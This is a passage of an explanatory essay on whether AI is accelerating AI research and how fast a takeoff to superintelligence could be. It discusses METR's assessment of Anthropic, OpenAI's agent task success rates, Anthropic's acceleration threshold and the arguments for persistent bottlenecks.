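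Whether the computing stays fixed depends on which technologies AI can improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data. The gains can take effect quickly because they run on existing chips.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI also designs better chips, which factories then have to produce.
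- In the full industrial loop, AI and robots also build the factories, equipment and power stations needed to make and run more chips.

The hardware loops start more slowly, but they could keep progress accelerating after the software loop had stalled. In the example, if research computing doubled every time AI labour did, the speed of research would double too, and s would return to 0.8. But if the need to build new factories made the first doubling take two years, ten doublings would take nearly nine years. Progress could then accelerate throughout the takeoff and still be slow enough for governments to respond.

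Davidson's 2023 model included growth in spending and hardware as well as software. Its median estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. The takeoff to superintelligence begins roughly where that period ends, so the model is evidence about how AI research might speed up, but not about how long the takeoff would last.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

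The most detailed evidence about the software loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

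METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimate that the pace had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement is a score that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
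| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A single large improvement could look like a faster pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's released models could fit a one-off jump when its Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate, but he argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out.

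METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check these judgements properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks.

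Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of overall progress. If training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and training compute is growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally to algorithms, and there are no extra experiments, labour must be 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra allows for research getting harder and suggests about 10, though she calls this figure very uncertain.

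Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised a staff survey's sample size and framing and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what exactly employees had to estimate in another survey and how long they spent on it.

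Some of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from giving its researchers more computing, rather than from better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company has a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments when its researchers become more productive. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out that Anthropic did so. After allowing for the extra computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent. If he is right, the software loop is weaker than METR's 80 per cent implies, and further acceleration will depend more on the supply of chips.

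Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's result does not show that the acceleration will compound. A doubling of the pace between two periods shows that progress sped up, but measuring s requires the lengths of several successive doublings.

### OpenAI's tasks and Anthropic's threshold

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the work of agents more directly. The company estimated how often they finished research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

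| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The success rates and task lengths are OpenAI's own estimates. The tasks researchers gave agents may also have changed between March and October, which would make the comparison less exact.

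The figures do not show how much faster research has become, because people still have to choose the tasks and deal with the failures. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI says people remain central to AI development, and some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents' work a day. At that price, the cost of computing could limit how many agents a company runs before the agents' abilities do.

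Anthropic's policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a formal threshold for acceleration, which is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

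METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Anthropic then told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurements.

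### The case for persistent bottlenecks

All these measurements are compatible with a slow takeoff. If AI did 46 per cent of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85 times as fast. Automating 90 per cent would raise the limit to 10 times, but only if the remaining tenth did not include the work that takes longest.

That last part may be hard to automate. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The benchmarks METR used may also be a poor guide to how well AI can choose which research to pursue.

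Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Cotra notes that AI must therefore keep making researchers more productive just to hold progress at its new pace. If AI's help stopped growing, progress would slow down even though researchers still had the same AI.

Research also involves delays that more thinking can't remove. Chemical reactions take time, and nobody can simulate complex organisms accurately enough to replace experiments on them. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that AI trained on human ideas may also be unable to form truly new concepts from raw data. If so, AI systems would have to develop new concepts by interacting with the physical world, and progress might be no faster than empirical science. Genewein and colleagues think collectives of AI systems could become superintelligent even if this barrier kept each system near human level.

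The growing difficulty of research is weaker evidence for a slow takeoff than it seems. Between the early 1970s and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. If AI had been doing the research and its speed had doubled each time, s would have been 1.15 ÷ 2 = 0.57, so each doubling would have taken just over half as long as the one before. Chip research may be a poor guide to AI software, but the example shows that progress can accelerate even as research gets harder. The case for a slow takeoff depends on something that AI labour cannot replace, such as experiments, factories or reliable evaluation.

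Forecasters who expected such limits to appear early have done badly so far. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a limit on experiments or chips could matter later, when AI has automated most of the other work.

### Measurements that would decide

The most useful measurement would be how long each of several successive doublings takes on a fixed scale. It would have to include unreleased models, since companies use them for their own research. Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also too wide for researchers to detect a 20 per cent change from one doubling to the next.

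Companies could also publish how much computing they use for experiments. If doubling times kept getting shorter while that amount stayed flat, AI labour would be driving the acceleration. If they got shorter only when the computing grew, Tadepalli's explanation would be more plausible, and forecasters would need to track chip supply. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion, so even evaluators inside a company may not get all the data they need.

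An experiment could separate the two causes more cleanly. A company could give some research teams its latest model and others last year's, give both groups the same computing power, and compare what they discovered over several months. This would slow the company's progress somewhat, which is one reason to doubt that it would volunteer.

OpenAI's success rates would be more informative if the company weighted them by how long each kind of work holds up a project. If agents went from completing half of all research tasks to nine tenths, while models kept improving at only twice the old rate, that would be strong evidence for a persistent bottleneck. A continued rise in the pace of improvement, including on work that nobody can check automatically, would count heavily against one.

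Such evidence may come late. In the fast version of the six-month example, 15 of the 27 months would have passed by the time a forecaster had seen three doublings.
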